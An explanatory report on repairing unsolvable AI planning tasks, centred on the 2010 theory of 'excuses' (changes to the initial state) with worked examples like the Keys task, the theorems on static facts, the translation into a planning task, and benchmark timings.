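# Repairing initial states and domain models so that an unsolvable planning task becomes solvable

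## What does it mean to repair a planning task that has no solution?

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a program that takes a description of a starting situation, a goal and a set of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Sometimes no such sequence exists. A household robot told to tidy the kitchen table may have no plan because the kitchen door is locked, because its sensors failed to detect that the door is open, or because whoever wrote its action definitions forgot that it can turn a handle.

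Reporting only failure doesn't help much in any of these cases. Some methods therefore look for a small change to the task that would make it solvable. *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first such method for ordinary planning. Their method changes the initial state, and they named such a change an excuse. Later methods instead change the definitions of the actions, which researchers call domain repair or model repair.

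### The planning task

Papers in the field differ in notation but share one core definition, which *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) gives in compact form. A planning task is a tuple ⟨F, A, I, G⟩, where F is a set of facts, A is a set of actions, I ⊆ F is the initial state and G ⊆ F is the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false, so n facts give 2ⁿ conceivable states.

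Each action a consists of three sets of facts. The preconditions PRE(a) must be true before anyone can take the action, the add effects ADD(a) become true when it happens, and the delete effects DEL(a) become false. An action is applicable in a state s if PRE(a) ⊆ s, and taking it there produces the state

γ(s, a) = (s \ DEL(a)) ∪ ADD(a).

Facts that the action does not mention stay as they were. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state left by the one before, that ends in a state containing every fact in G. The final state may contain other facts, so many states can satisfy the same goal. If G already holds in the initial state, the empty sequence is a plan.

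A task is unsolvable if no sequence of its actions, however long, ends in a state containing G. A planner that runs out of time has not shown that a task is unsolvable. An exhaustive search would settle the question in principle, because the number of states is finite and cutting the loop out of a plan that visits a state twice leaves a shorter plan that still works.

In this invented example, a robot at a warehouse loading dock needs to get into an aisle. The task has four facts: at-dock, at-aisle, announced and aisle-clear. The initial state is {at-dock}, the goal is {at-aisle}, and there are two actions.

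| Action | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter | at-dock, aisle-clear | at-aisle | at-dock |
| announce | at-dock | announced | none |

Four facts allow sixteen states, but the robot can reach only two of them. In {at-dock}, the action enter is not applicable because aisle-clear is missing, but the action announce is applicable and leads to {at-dock, announced}. There, a second announce changes nothing, and enter is still not applicable. Neither reachable state contains at-aisle, so the task is unsolvable. The cause is that aisle-clear is false at the start and is a static fact, meaning one that no action in the model can change.

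### PDDL, schemas and ground actions

Realistic tasks are written in a planning language rather than as a flat list of facts. Most planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) described in *PDDL* for a planning competition held that year. They meant the language to express only the "physics" of a domain: which properties things can have, which actions are possible and what those actions do. It leaves out advice on how to search for a plan.

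A PDDL task consists of two files, as *Semantic Partial Grounding via LLMs* (2026) describes. The domain file contains the object types, the predicates (properties and relations with variables in place of particular objects) and the action schemas. The problem file contains the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Below, "domain model" means the content of the domain file, which many tasks with different initial states and goals can share.

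An action schema is an action with variables in it. In PDDL, where variables start with a question mark and "not" marks a delete effect, the warehouse action enter might look like this:

```
(:action enter
  :parameters (?r - robot ?a - aisle)
  :precondition (and (at-dock ?r) (aisle-clear ?a))
  :effect (and (at-aisle ?r ?a) (not (at-dock ?r))))
```

Grounding replaces the variables in a schema with actual objects, which yields ground actions. With one robot and one aisle, the schema has a single ground instance, the enter action in the table above. With five robots and forty aisles, it has two hundred. *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* (Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati) gives a similar example from a delivery domain, where one predicate for "package ?p is at location ?l" stands for m · n facts when there are m packages and n locations. The number of facts grows exponentially with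 the number of arguments. Actions with many arguments produce the most ground instances. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) uses a block-stacking domain with an action that picks up a tower of two blocks. Grounding creates one copy of this action for every ordered pair of blocks, so a hundred blocks give 9,900 copies.

The split into two files affects how widely a repair applies. Adding a fact to a problem file changes only that task, whereas removing (aisle-clear ?a) from the schema lets every robot enter every aisle without clearance in every task that uses the domain file. Schemas also limit which changes are possible. The action drive(?t, ?l1, ?l2), which moves truck ?t from one location to another, can gain or lose conditions on those three arguments. Bercher and colleagues explain that it can't be given a precondition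 about another truck, because the schema has no variable for one.

### Which part to change

Göbelbecker and colleagues list the goal, the initial state and the actions as parts of a task that a repair could alter. They also allow a repair to add objects, since the task description of a robot that has not yet seen the whole building may omit a key that exists. In the warehouse task, either adding aisle-clear to the initial state or deleting it from the preconditions of enter makes a one-step plan possible.

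*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) gives a delivery example in which changing the initial state makes the task solvable. A truck, some meat and some coffee are at a depot, and the driver is at a coffee shop. The goal is to have the meat at the butchery and the coffee at the coffee shop. No plan exists, because the roads have no pedestrian access and the driver cannot get to the truck. If the driver starts at the depot instead, six actions suffice: load the meat, load the coffee, drive to the butchery, unload the meat, drive to the coffee shop, and unload the coffee.

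Weakening the goal would be the easiest repair, since any task with an empty goal is solved by doing nothing. Researchers usually do not count it as a repair, roughly for that reason. Göbelbecker and colleagues observe that it turns the search for an excuse into over-subscription planning, an established problem in which the planner chooses which of several goals to pursue. They add that people would not normally see ignoring a goal as an explanation. Someone who wants the robot in the aisle learns nothing from hearing that the task is easy if the robot stays at the dock. The same reasoning rules out writing the goal into the initial state. Changing effects carries a similar risk, and Gigante and colleagues leave effects alone partly because a repair could otherwise make the first action of the plan produce the goal directly.

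Excluding goal changes is a convention, but Gigante and colleagues allow them as one of their three classes. Giving up part of a goal is sometimes sensible. Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, survey a separate literature on this, with examples like parking a car further from the destination when the road is blocked. Some of these methods assign a cost to each goal in advance, while others generate a substitute goal during execution and weigh its distance from the original against the cost of reaching it.

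In 2010, Göbelbecker and colleagues chose to repair the initial state rather than the actions, mostly for practical reasons. There are far fewer ways to change the initial state, and such changes seemed to them the most intuitive kind of explanation. They grant that changing the actions may sometimes be the better repair, for instance if the model has no action for unlocking a door. Some changes to the initial state make no sense, such as placing a truck at the depot and the butchery simultaneously. The bare definition of a task does not rule these out, so a repair method needs either extra plausibility conditions or a representation that gives each truck exactly one location.

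In their work on shielding, Pozanco and colleagues define an edit as adding or removing one fact in an action's preconditions, add effects or delete effects. Removing a precondition, adding an add effect or removing a delete effect is a loosening edit, which can give the task new plans but cannot invalidate existing ones. The reverse changes are tightening edits, and Pozanco and colleagues prove that every plan of a tightened task was already a plan of the original. Both results depend on preconditions and goals only requiring facts to be true. If an action can also require a fact to be false, as in the definition that Bercher and colleagues use, one extra fact can block a plan that used to work.

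The shielding work uses tightening edits to make the task unsolvable. In its example, an approval workflow, the "goal" is a state that should never occur, in which an application is both approved and escalated. When the documents have been submitted and there are concerns about the client, submitting the application, escalating it and then approving it directly leads to this state. A plan here is evidence of a flaw, and the repair eliminates the plan. Whether the absence of a plan indicates a problem with a model therefore depends on what the goal represents.

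### A statement or a correction

A repair can be a statement of what would have to be different for the task to be solvable, or a correction that somebody then adopts. Göbelbecker and colleagues use the first sense. They treat an excuse as a counterfactual, such as "if the kitchen door were unlocked, the robot could tidy the table." An excuse can be useful even if nobody acts on it. It can help a person debugging the model find a likely cause of the failure, or give the robot something specific to ask for. The planner cannot bring about the changed state itself, because otherwise the task would already have had a plan.

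Adopting the change is a further step, and for an initial state it can mean two things. Someone may change the world to match, by clearing the aisle, or conclude that the description was wrong and the aisle was already clear. The 2010 work grew partly out of cases of the second kind in DESIRE, a household robot project, where the vision component would fail to detect an object on a table and the planner then had nothing to work with. If someone adds the fact to the file while the aisle is still blocked, the planner will return a plan that is valid in the model but unsafe or impossible in the building.

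When a repair changes action definitions, it is easier to assume without noticing that the change corrects an error. A precondition may reflect a physical limit, a modeller's mistake, or an intended restriction, and all three look the same in PDDL. In the survey on counterfactual reasoning, Pozanco and colleagues remark that the term "model repair" presupposes that the set of actions is flawed and needs correcting. Showing that it is flawed requires evidence beyond the task's unsolvability, such as a plan known to work in practice.

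Two related problems, model learning and plan repair, have similar names. Model learning, or model acquisition, produces action definitions from data such as recorded plans, as in the recent *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026). Bercher and colleagues distinguish it from model repair by how developed the starting model is. Learning starts with a model that is empty or at best syntactically correct, while repair can start with one that already solves some tasks, and may need no further input than a property the repaired model should have. The distinction is not sharp, and they treat learning as a special case of repair. Plan repair changes the plan and leaves the model alone. It applies when execution reaches an unexpected state or the goals change partway, as Fox, Gerevini and colleagues describe in *Plan stability*. In an example from *HTN Plan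 Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), a traveller's flight is cancelled after they have checked a bag and ordered a meal at the airport. The traveller needs new steps from that point on, but the definition of taking a flight can stay the same.

### Conditions on the whole course of a plan

A goal constrains only the last state of a plan. Many requirements concern what happens along the way, and researchers usually write these in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. LTL adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". "Always p" means that p holds now and in every later state, "eventually p" means that p holds now or in some later state, and "next p" means that p holds in the next state. The original logic deals with infinite sequences, but plans end, so work on planning often uses the finite version, which De Giacomo and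 Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*.

Suppose that the warehouse aisle is clear at the start and that the robot announces itself and then enters. The plan passes through three states:

- s₀ = {at-dock, aisle-clear}
- s₁ = {at-dock, aisle-clear, announced}
- s₂ = {at-aisle, aisle-clear, announced}

"Eventually at-aisle" is true of this sequence because of s₂, and "next announced" is true at s₀ because of s₁. The rule "always, if at-aisle then announced" is also true, since the robot has announced itself in the only state where it is in the aisle. A plan with only enter also reaches the goal but breaks this rule. For finite sequences, "next" needs a convention for the last state. Since s₂ has no next state, "next p" is false there under the strong reading and true under the weak reading.

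A condition of this sort is a trace constraint. PDDL had something similar from the beginning. The manual by Ghallab and colleagues includes safety constraints, such as one that forbids a software robot to delete files without a tape backup. These were weaker than "always", because a plan could violate one midway as long as it held again at the end, and the robot did not have to fix violations that existed beforehand. According to *PDDL papers*, a list of the language's versions published by ICAPS, the planning field's main conference, the subset for the 2000 competition left out safety constraints and other features that the first competition had not used. Constraints on the course of a plan returned with PDDL 3.0, the version for the 2006 competition. Mantenoglou and colleagues work with five of the forms it offers, including "always", "sometime" and "sometime before", which can require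 one thing to precede another.

Gigante and colleagues distinguish between existential constraints on a repair, which at least one plan of the changed task must satisfy, and universal constraints, which every plan must satisfy. For universal constraints, they also require that the changed task has a plan, because an unsolvable task would otherwise satisfy any universal constraint. In their delivery example, a user who wants the truck back at the depot after all deliveries, whichever plan the planner picks, is imposing a universal constraint.

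Such a rule can be enforced in two ways. A planner can keep the actions as they are and discard sequences that violate it, or someone can change the actions' preconditions and effects so that no violating plan exists. Bercher and colleagues count only the second as model repair. For the warehouse's announcement rule, this repair would mean adding the precondition announced to the action enter.

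## What counts as a good excuse for finding no plan?

DESIRE, the household robot project behind the theory of excuses, began in 2006 with German public funding and aimed to build robots that could work close to people in everyday surroundings. *The DESIRE Service Robotics Initiative* (Plöger, Pervölz et al., 2008) describes how components such as the vision system sent information to the planner, which merged it into a single abstract state. A command like "Take a plate!" became the logical goal that the robot is holding some plate. If the cameras missed the only plate, the planner could not find a plan for that goal.

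Göbelbecker and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DESIRE's planner, report that this kind of sensor failure was common. They wanted the robot to tell its user what had gone wrong. Individual components could already do some of this, each within its own specialty. According to Plöger and colleagues, a component that failed could return a "Wish List", such as a request to move the camera because part of the table was out of view. An excuse gives a similar hint for the whole planning task, and a program can compute it without built-in knowledge of cameras or tables.

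A proof that no plan exists is another possible answer. Some planners can produce such proofs, called unsolvability certificates, but *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) finds them not very satisfying as explanations.

### The Keys task

The running example in the 2010 theory is a task with three rooms. Door 1 connects room 0 to room 1, and door 2 connects room 0 to room 2. A robot can pick up keys, unlock doors and walk through unlocked ones. Its goal is to be in room 1.

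| Variable | Initial value |
|---|---|
| position of the robot | room 0 |
| position of key 1 | room 2 |
| position of key 2 | room 1 |
| what key 1 opens | door 1 |
| what key 2 opens | door 2 |
| door 1 | locked |
| door 2 | locked |

The robot is stuck because each key lies behind the door that the other key opens. Many changes to the initial state would help. The robot could already be in room 1, door 1 could be unlocked, the robot could be carrying key 1, either key could be in room 0, or there could be a third key that isn't in the task description. The theory has to define which of these changes count as excuses, and which excuses are better than others.

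### The definition and the ban on goal facts

Göbelbecker and colleagues describe states with variables that can take many values, as in the table, instead of separate true-or-false facts. Each variable has only one value at a time, so no excuse can put a key in two rooms at once.

Using variables with more than two values excludes many impossible states, even in small tasks. Helmert's *The Fast Downward Planning System* gives an example in which a parcel can be at one of seven locations or inside one of four vehicles. Eleven true-or-false facts about its position have 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, of which only eleven make sense, whereas a single variable with eleven values allows only those eleven. Helmert's planner finds such groups of facts automatically. In the 2010 theory, a variable may also be undefined, so a state can represent an object whose position nobody has recorded.

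For the formal definition, write the unsolvable task as ⟨Δ, C, s₀, s\*⟩, where Δ is the domain model, C the set of objects, s₀ the initial state and s\* the goal. An excuse is a pair E₁ = ⟨C₁, s₁⟩, consisting of a new set of objects and a new initial state, that meets three conditions:

- The changed task ⟨Δ, C₁, s₁, s\*⟩ has a plan.
- C ⊆ C₁, so the excuse may add objects but not delete them.
- No variable that differs between s₀ and s₁ contributes to the goal.

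A variable contributes to the goal if, in some state where the goal is false, setting that variable to some value would make the goal true. In the Keys task, the robot's position contributes to the goal, so no excuse may change it.

The paper gives a practical reason for the ban on deleting objects. Deleting an object is occasionally the only change that helps, but changing the object's properties nearly always has the same effect. The ban on changing goal variables is somewhat wider than needed to stop an excuse from granting the goal, because it covers every value of the variable, not just the value the goal requires. In the delivery example from the previous section, moving the driver to the depot is a legitimate excuse, since the goal concerns only the meat and the coffee. If the goal also required the driver to finish at the coffee shop, the same move would break the rule, even though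 all the deliveries would still have to be made.

Later researchers have kept the ban anyway. Herzig, Menezes and colleagues, in *On the revision of planning tasks*, exclude the goal's variables when they change an initial state. Welt, Lodemann and colleagues, in *Calculating Optimal Corrections for Unsolvable Planning Problems*, repair a task by deleting whole variables. They keep the goal's variables, partly because they think a repair should preserve what the modeller intended.

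This restriction leaves some unsolvable tasks without an excuse. If the goal is a painted door and the model has no action for painting, the only change that would help is forbidden. Welt and colleagues offer a quick test for their own version of the problem. The test deletes every variable outside the goal, and if the task is still unsolvable, no permitted deletion can help.

### Acceptable excuses

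An excuse should change no more than necessary. Putting both keys in room 0 is an excuse, but putting either key there is enough. With key 1 the robot opens door 1 directly, and with key 2 it opens door 2, fetches key 1 from room 2 and then opens door 1.

Göbelbecker and colleagues call an excuse acceptable if no other excuse requires only some of its changes. The symmetric difference s₀ △ s₁ contains the assignments that appear in exactly one of the two states. An excuse ⟨C₁, s₁⟩ is at least as acceptable as ⟨C₂, s₂⟩ if C₁ ⊆ C₂ and s₀ △ s₁ ⊆ s₀ △ s₂. The acceptable excuses are the minimal ones under this ordering.

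This test compares sets of changes by inclusion, not by size. Suppose one excuse adds a third key, places it in room 0 and makes it fit door 1, while another simply unlocks door 1. The first needs a new object and two new facts, and the second needs only one change. Both are acceptable because neither set of changes contains the other. Herzig and colleagues instead count the variables that differ and keep only the states with the smallest count, which would rule out the third key.

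### Good excuses

"Door 1 is locked" is true but not very informative if the robot could have unlocked the door itself with the key. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore prefer one excuse over another if its changes account for the other's changes.

Let E₁ = ⟨C₁, s₁⟩ be an acceptable excuse, and let π be a plan that solves the task it produces. The conditions that must hold at the start for π to run from s₁ and reach the goal are written nec(s₁, π, s\*). A new task has these conditions as its goal and starts from the original state s₀. If another acceptable excuse E₂ is also an acceptable excuse for this new task, E₂ is at least as good as E₁. E₂ is better if E₁ is not also at least as good as E₂.

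The published formula has the state of E₂ where this report has s₁. That must be a misprint, because the plan π solves the task changed by E₁ and may not be executable from the state of E₂. For example, if E₁ unlocks door 1, π is to walk through it. If E₂ puts key 1 in room 0, the door starts out locked and π fails immediately.

With the subscript corrected, the test can compare two excuses, E₁, which unlocks door 1, and E₂, which unlocks door 2. The plan for E₁ needs the robot in room 0, a connection through door 1, and door 1 unlocked. Under E₂, the robot can walk into room 2, take key 1, return to room 0 and unlock door 1, which establishes everything the plan for E₁ needs. E₂ is therefore at least as good as E₁, and for this reason Göbelbecker and colleagues call the unlocked door 1 an unsatisfactory excuse.

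### Cyclic excuses

Sometimes two excuses account for each other. The authors compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket", in which every step of mending the bucket depends on another and the last one needs a working bucket. In their example, one excuse unlocks door 2 and the other has the robot carrying key 2. With key 2, the robot can unlock door 2. With door 2 unlocked, it can fetch key 1, open door 1 and pick up key 2 in room 1. (Strictly, it must also put key 1 back in room 2, because the plan for the second excuse collects it there.)

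Neither excuse in such a pair is better than the other, but a third excuse may be better than both. For example, adding a new key would be better, since no action can produce one. Göbelbecker and colleagues nevertheless find cyclic excuses at least as intuitive as excuses with invented objects. They define an excuse as good if no other excuse is better, or if it and a different excuse are each at least as good as the other.

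Read literally, this definition again makes an unlocked door 1 a good excuse. Key 2, which opens door 2, is behind door 1, so an unlocked door 1 accounts for an unlocked door 2 just as much as the reverse. (This assumes that the unlocking action doesn't require the door to be locked, but the paper's own cycle assumes this too.) The paper doesn't mention this consequence. The definition does give the intended result if the task has no key 2. Unlocking door 1 then doesn't help the robot with door 2, while unlocking door 2 still gives it key 1, so an unlocked door 1 is an acceptable excuse but not a good one.

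The definition seems to separate surface causes from deeper ones only where the dependencies run one way. It treats all members of a cycle alike, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

### Perfect excuses

Each variable has a cost for changing it, and the cost of an excuse is the sum of the costs of its changes. A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost.

In the Keys task, suppose adding an object has a high cost. If changing a lock costs 3 and changing a key's position costs 2, the perfect excuses are those that move one key. If these two costs are swapped, the perfect excuses are those that unlock one door. The only firm requirement is that costs respect the acceptability ordering, so that an excuse never costs more than another that includes all its changes. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge that the costs are estimates, since the planner has no actions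 that would make the changes and therefore no real costs to use.

### When good excuses change only static facts

If a good excuse is one that no deeper excuse explains, good excuses should consist of changes that no action could have brought about. Göbelbecker and colleagues prove that they do under certain conditions, which refer to two kinds of graph that Helmert uses in his planner. When these conditions hold, a search for excuses can ignore most changes.

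The nodes of a variable's domain transition graph are the values the variable can take. An arrow leads from one value to another if some action can make that change, and its label lists the values other variables must have for the action to apply. If the variable is a key's position, an arrow leads from each room to "carried by the robot", and its label is the condition that the robot is in that room.

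The causal graph has the variables as nodes. An arrow leads from u to v if some action that changes v has a precondition on u, or if one action changes both. In the Keys domain, picking up a key depends on where the robot is, unlocking a door depends on where the key is, and moving depends on whether the door is unlocked. The arrows therefore form a cycle from the robot's position to the key's position, to the lock, and back to the robot's position.

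A change is static if the domain transition graph has no path from the old value to the new one, even ignoring the labels. Any change to a static fact, such as which door a key opens, is static. Giving a position to an object whose position was undefined is also static if no action can do that, as with the plate that DESIRE's cameras missed.

Theorem 5 in the 2010 paper concerns domains that meet three conditions:

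- The causal graph has no cycles.
- Every non-static variable is strongly connected, meaning that the actions can in principle take it from any value that matters for the goal to any other such value.
- Every static variable is mutex-free, meaning that changing it to enable one step never blocks another.

In such a domain, every good excuse contains only static changes.

Two common patterns guarantee that a variable is mutex-free. In the first, all the actions that depend on the variable need the same value. In the second, an action does not specify which object it uses. For example, a robot can unlock a door with any key that fits, so an excuse can always add a new key without changing the existing ones.

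The proof shows that for any excuse with a non-static change, there is a better excuse. Suppose an excuse moves a parcel from one depot to another, and the model has actions for transporting parcels. The parcel's domain transition graph then has a path between the two depots. A second excuse can be built from static changes alone, chosen to make every static condition along the relevant paths true. Mutex-freeness ensures that these changes don't interfere with one another. After them, a planner can move the parcel along its path. Some steps may need a truck in a particular place, and the same argument then applies to the truck. This chain of dependencies ends because the causal graph has no cycles. Strong connectedness lets the planner return the truck to where the first excuse's plan needs it. The second excuse therefore accounts for the first. Since no action makes static changes, the first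 excuse can't account for the second and so isn't good.

Helmert observed that a task always has a plan if its causal graph has no cycles, every variable is strongly connected, and no condition requires two values of one variable at once. Theorem 5 extends this to tasks that also contain static variables. In a domain that meets the theorem's conditions, only the static facts can make a task unsolvable.

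### Where the conditions fail

An invented example shows what goes wrong without the conditions on variables. A robot can open a valve but never close it. Filling a tank requires an open valve, and starting the engine requires a full tank and a closed valve. The valve starts closed and the tank starts empty, so no plan can start the engine. "The tank is already full" is then a good excuse, even though the model has an action for filling tanks. The valve isn't strongly connected, because the robot can't close it again after opening it to fill the tank.

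In the other example, the static variable is a workshop's supply voltage. Drilling a part needs 110 volts, polishing it needs 230, and the robot can polish only a drilled part. With the supply at 230 volts, no plan produces a polished part. Changing the voltage would permit drilling but prevent polishing, so the voltage isn't mutex-free. The good excuse is that somebody has already drilled the part, which is again a change that an action in the model could make.

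The ban on cycles is the most restrictive condition. Any action that changes two variables at once creates a cycle in the causal graph. Helmert reports that when the variables are true-or-false facts, only one of the common benchmark domains has a graph without cycles, and he calls that domain trivial. Variables with many values help in some domains. They remove the cycles from LOGISTICS, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, but not from GRID, a domain with keys and locked locations, and they hardly help in block stacking.

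Theorem 6 therefore allows cycles, provided that each one contains at least one mutex-free variable. Every good excuse then contains only static changes or changes that involve a variable on a cycle. The proof deletes all effects on these mutex-free variables, which makes them static and removes the cycles, so the argument for Theorem 5 applies. Any explanation that works with the reduced actions also works with the full ones.

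How much Theorem 6 excludes depends on the domain. In the Keys domain it excludes nothing, because the robot's position, the keys' positions and the locks all lie on the cycle and everything else is static. In a domain where only a few variables lie on cycles, it can exclude most variables. Göbelbecker and colleagues concede that many common domains as a whole do not satisfy the conditions, but they argue that enough of the variables usually do for a search restricted to static and cyclic changes to run much faster and lose little quality.

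In the warehouse example, the static fact aisle-clear could be a missing observation or an intended restriction, and the difference matters for safety rules. Herzig and colleagues show that even the availability of an action can become a static fact. They give each action an extra precondition that it is available, and no action changes these new facts. Adding one of them to the initial state then has the same effect as adding the action to the model, though only for actions already written down. This covers the case of a robot with no action for unlocking doors.

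The survey by Pozanco and colleagues describes a different use for static facts, in tasks that already have a plan. Borrajo and Veloso compute in advance which changes to static facts, such as a new road to an isolated depot, would permit a better plan. Their system monitors those facts during execution and replans if one changes.

### Counterfactuals, abduction and diagnosis

Göbelbecker and colleagues follow the philosopher David Lewis in treating excuses as counterfactuals. Roughly, Lewis held that "if A were true, C would be true" is correct when, among the situations where A is true, C is true in those most like the actual one. For an excuse, C is the statement that a plan exists, and the search is for an A that makes C true while changing the initial state as little as possible.

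Herzig and colleagues make this precise using a distinction from the study of belief change between an update, which records that the world has changed, and a revision, which corrects a mistaken belief about an unchanged world. They class a change to the initial state as an update, but note that both operations give the same result when the initial state is fully known. In that case, the mathematics alone can't show whether someone should unlock the door or correct a file that wrongly lists it as locked. When the initial state is only partly known, the results can differ, and Herzig and colleagues suggest that revision is then the right operation.

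Finding excuses is also closely related to abduction and diagnosis. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Diagnosis, in the form Raymond Reiter developed in 1987, is the search for a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty, would make a system's description consistent with its behaviour. Welt and colleagues borrow directly from this work. If deleting a set of variables leaves a task unsolvable, deleting only some of them can't help either, so every successful repair must delete at least one variable outside that set. Each failed attempt therefore narrows the search for the smallest repair.

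Göbelbecker and colleagues see parallels in these fields to acceptable, good and perfect excuses, as long as there are no cycles. The main difference, they say, is that logical approaches use a fixed background theory, while planning has actions that change the state. They suggest this may be why cyclic excuses matter in planning but had attracted little interest in logic.

The later paper *Robot task planning and explanation in open and uncertain worlds*, by Hanheide, Göbelbecker and colleagues, describes Dora, a robot that searched an office building for a magazine. Dora's explanations for failed searches are closer to diagnosis, because it looked for the most probable assumptions that would account for its observations instead of the minimum-cost change that would permit a plan. In one test, the experimenters hid the magazine, shut Dora in a meeting room and told it what kind of room it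 was in. Dora's best explanation was that the magazine was inside a container in the room. In another run, Dora assigned a lower probability to having found a meeting room, and it concluded that the magazine did not exist.

A probable explanation can still be wrong. In one of the ordinary searches, a perception error kept Dora out of the office where the magazine lay. It searched the meeting room instead and inferred that the magazine was hidden in a container there. Hanheide and colleagues therefore gave Dora a way to check its explanations. In two further runs, it went to find a person and asked whether the meeting room had a container and whether the magazine was inside.

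## How can an ordinary planner find an excuse?

An excuse changes the initial state, and planners find sequences of changes. Göbelbecker and colleagues therefore translate the search for an excuse into a new planning task that an existing planner can solve. The new task keeps the original actions and adds others that alter the initial state. A plan for it first alters the initial state and then solves the altered task, so the plan's opening steps are the excuse.

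### The translation

The translation first identifies which facts are worth changing. It follows the causal graph backwards from the goal, collecting the values that each variable may need to take. It then searches for values from which the needed values can be reached only through a static change. Variables on a cycle of the causal graph are also candidates, as Theorem 6 requires.

For each candidate, the translation adds an action that overwrites the old value with a new one. In the Keys domain, the action for a key's position might look like this in PDDL, where a place is either a room or the robot itself:

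```
(:action set-key-pos
  :parameters (?k - key ?old ?new - place)
  :precondition (and (not (started)) (not (unused ?k))
                     (= (key_pos ?k) ?old))
  :effect (assign (key_pos ?k) ?new))
```

The translation has to respect the ban on changing the goal's variables, or the planner could simply place the robot in room 1. The published description doesn't repeat the ban here.

The fact "started" confines these changes to the beginning of the plan. It is false at first, every ordinary action makes it true, and no action makes it false again. Without it, some plans would not correspond to any initial state. In the earlier workshop example, the planner could then set the supply to 110 volts, drill the part, set the supply to 230 volts and polish the part.

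An excuse may also add objects, but planners can't normally create objects during a search. The translation therefore includes spare objects from the start and marks each as unused, so that ordinary actions can't involve them. Another new action activates a spare, again only before "started" becomes true. If the spare is a key, for example, the planner can then give it a position and a door that it fits. In theory an excuse could need an unreasonable number of new objects, so Göbelbecker and colleagues allow only a small fixed number of each type.

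The last step is to set the costs. A planner that minimises total cost might choose a worse excuse because it leads to a shorter plan. To prevent this, the translation multiplies the cost of every change by a constant α, an upper bound on the length of plans for the original task. (If the costs of two excuses can differ by less than 1, α has to be larger still.)

### The Keys task, translated

Suppose, as before, that changing a lock costs 3, changing a key's position costs 2 and adding an object has a high cost. If each ordinary action costs 1, the six single changes with the lowest costs compare as follows.

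| Change to the initial state | Cost of change | Steps still needed | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 is unlocked | 3 | 1 | 4 | 301 |
| Door 2 is unlocked | 3 | 5 | 8 | 305 |
| Robot carries key 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 202 |
| Key 1 is in room 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 203 |
| Robot carries key 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 206 |
| Key 2 is in room 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 207 |

Without scaling, unlocking door 1 ties for first place, although it is one of the two highest-cost changes. With α = 100, all four changes to a key's position rank above both changes to a lock, and plan length only breaks ties.

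The optimal plan then has three steps. The action set-key-pos moves key 1 from room 2 to the robot, the robot unlocks door 1, and the robot walks into room 1. Unlocking the door is the first ordinary action, so the excuse is the change made before it. If the robot were carrying key 1, it could get to room 1.

### What the resulting excuse guarantees

By Theorem 7 in the 2010 paper, the excuse in an optimal plan for the translated task is always acceptable, meaning that no other excuse uses only some of its changes. If there were such an excuse, the planner could reach it by leaving out at least one change action. Leaving that action out would outweigh any extra steps later, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

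By Theorem 8, if this excuse changes only static facts, it is also perfect, meaning that it has the lowest cost of all good excuses. It is good because no action can change a static fact, and it has the lowest cost because a lower-cost excuse would have given a lower-cost plan.

This last step assumes that the new actions can produce every good excuse, which may be false in domains that violate the conditions of Theorems 5 and 6. In the earlier example of a valve that the robot can open but not close, "the tank is already full" is a good excuse. But the model already has an action for filling tanks, so the translation doesn't add an action that changes the tank's level directly. The translated task therefore also has no plan.

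Theorem 8 doesn't cover the Keys task, because a key's position isn't static. In such cases the method works backwards, as in the test for good excuses, by making the plan's starting conditions the new goal and searching for an excuse again. Here, the new goal is for the robot to be in room 0 holding key 1. The lowest-cost excuse is that the robot carries key 2, so the next round searches for a way to get key 2 out of room 1. If a round produces only excuses already found, the method has completed a cycle and picks the lowest-cost excuse on it. If a round finds no excuse, the method keeps the previous one.

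Working backwards doesn't guarantee the lowest-cost excuse. A deeper excuse may have a higher cost than the one it explains, so the method can return a good excuse even when another good excuse for the same task has a lower cost.

### How fast it runs

Göbelbecker and colleagues tested the translation on 17 tasks from three planning-competition domains: Logistics, Rovers and Storage. They damaged each task by randomly deleting facts, or by deleting objects that every plan needed. In Logistics, for example, they removed all the aeroplanes, or all the trucks in one city. They repeated the damage over four rounds, each starting from the previous round's tasks, which gave 68 damaged tasks. Every change cost 1, except that giving a value to an undefined variable cost 0.5.

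They ran Helmert's planner in two configurations, with limits of 30 minutes and 2 GB of memory. The optimal search used the standard A\* algorithm, which finds a lowest-cost plan if its estimates of the remaining cost are never too high. The fast search used a version of A\* that multiplies these estimates by five, which usually finds a plan sooner but doesn't guarantee the lowest cost.

The fast search found an excuse for 60 of the 68 damaged tasks, and the optimal search found one for 29. On 21 of those 29, the fast search's excuse was also optimal. A second experiment used larger Keys tasks, in which the rooms form a ring and the robot needs either the key to the first door or for that door to be unlocked.

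| Task | Fast search | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|
| logistics-08, round 1 | 1.27 s, cost 1 | 276.99 s, cost 1 |
| logistics-08, round 4 | 0.96 s, cost 5.5 | 1,759.87 s, cost 4.5 |
| rovers-04, round 2 | 68.60 s, cost 5 | 22.01 s, cost 2 |
| storage-10, round 4 | 257.10 s, cost 4 | none found |
| Keys, 5 rooms | 1.75 s, cost 1 | 4.23 s, cost 1 |
| Keys, 12 rooms | 72.65 s, cost 2 | 1,175.23 s, cost 1 |
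| Keys, 16 rooms | 821.82 s, cost 2 | none found |

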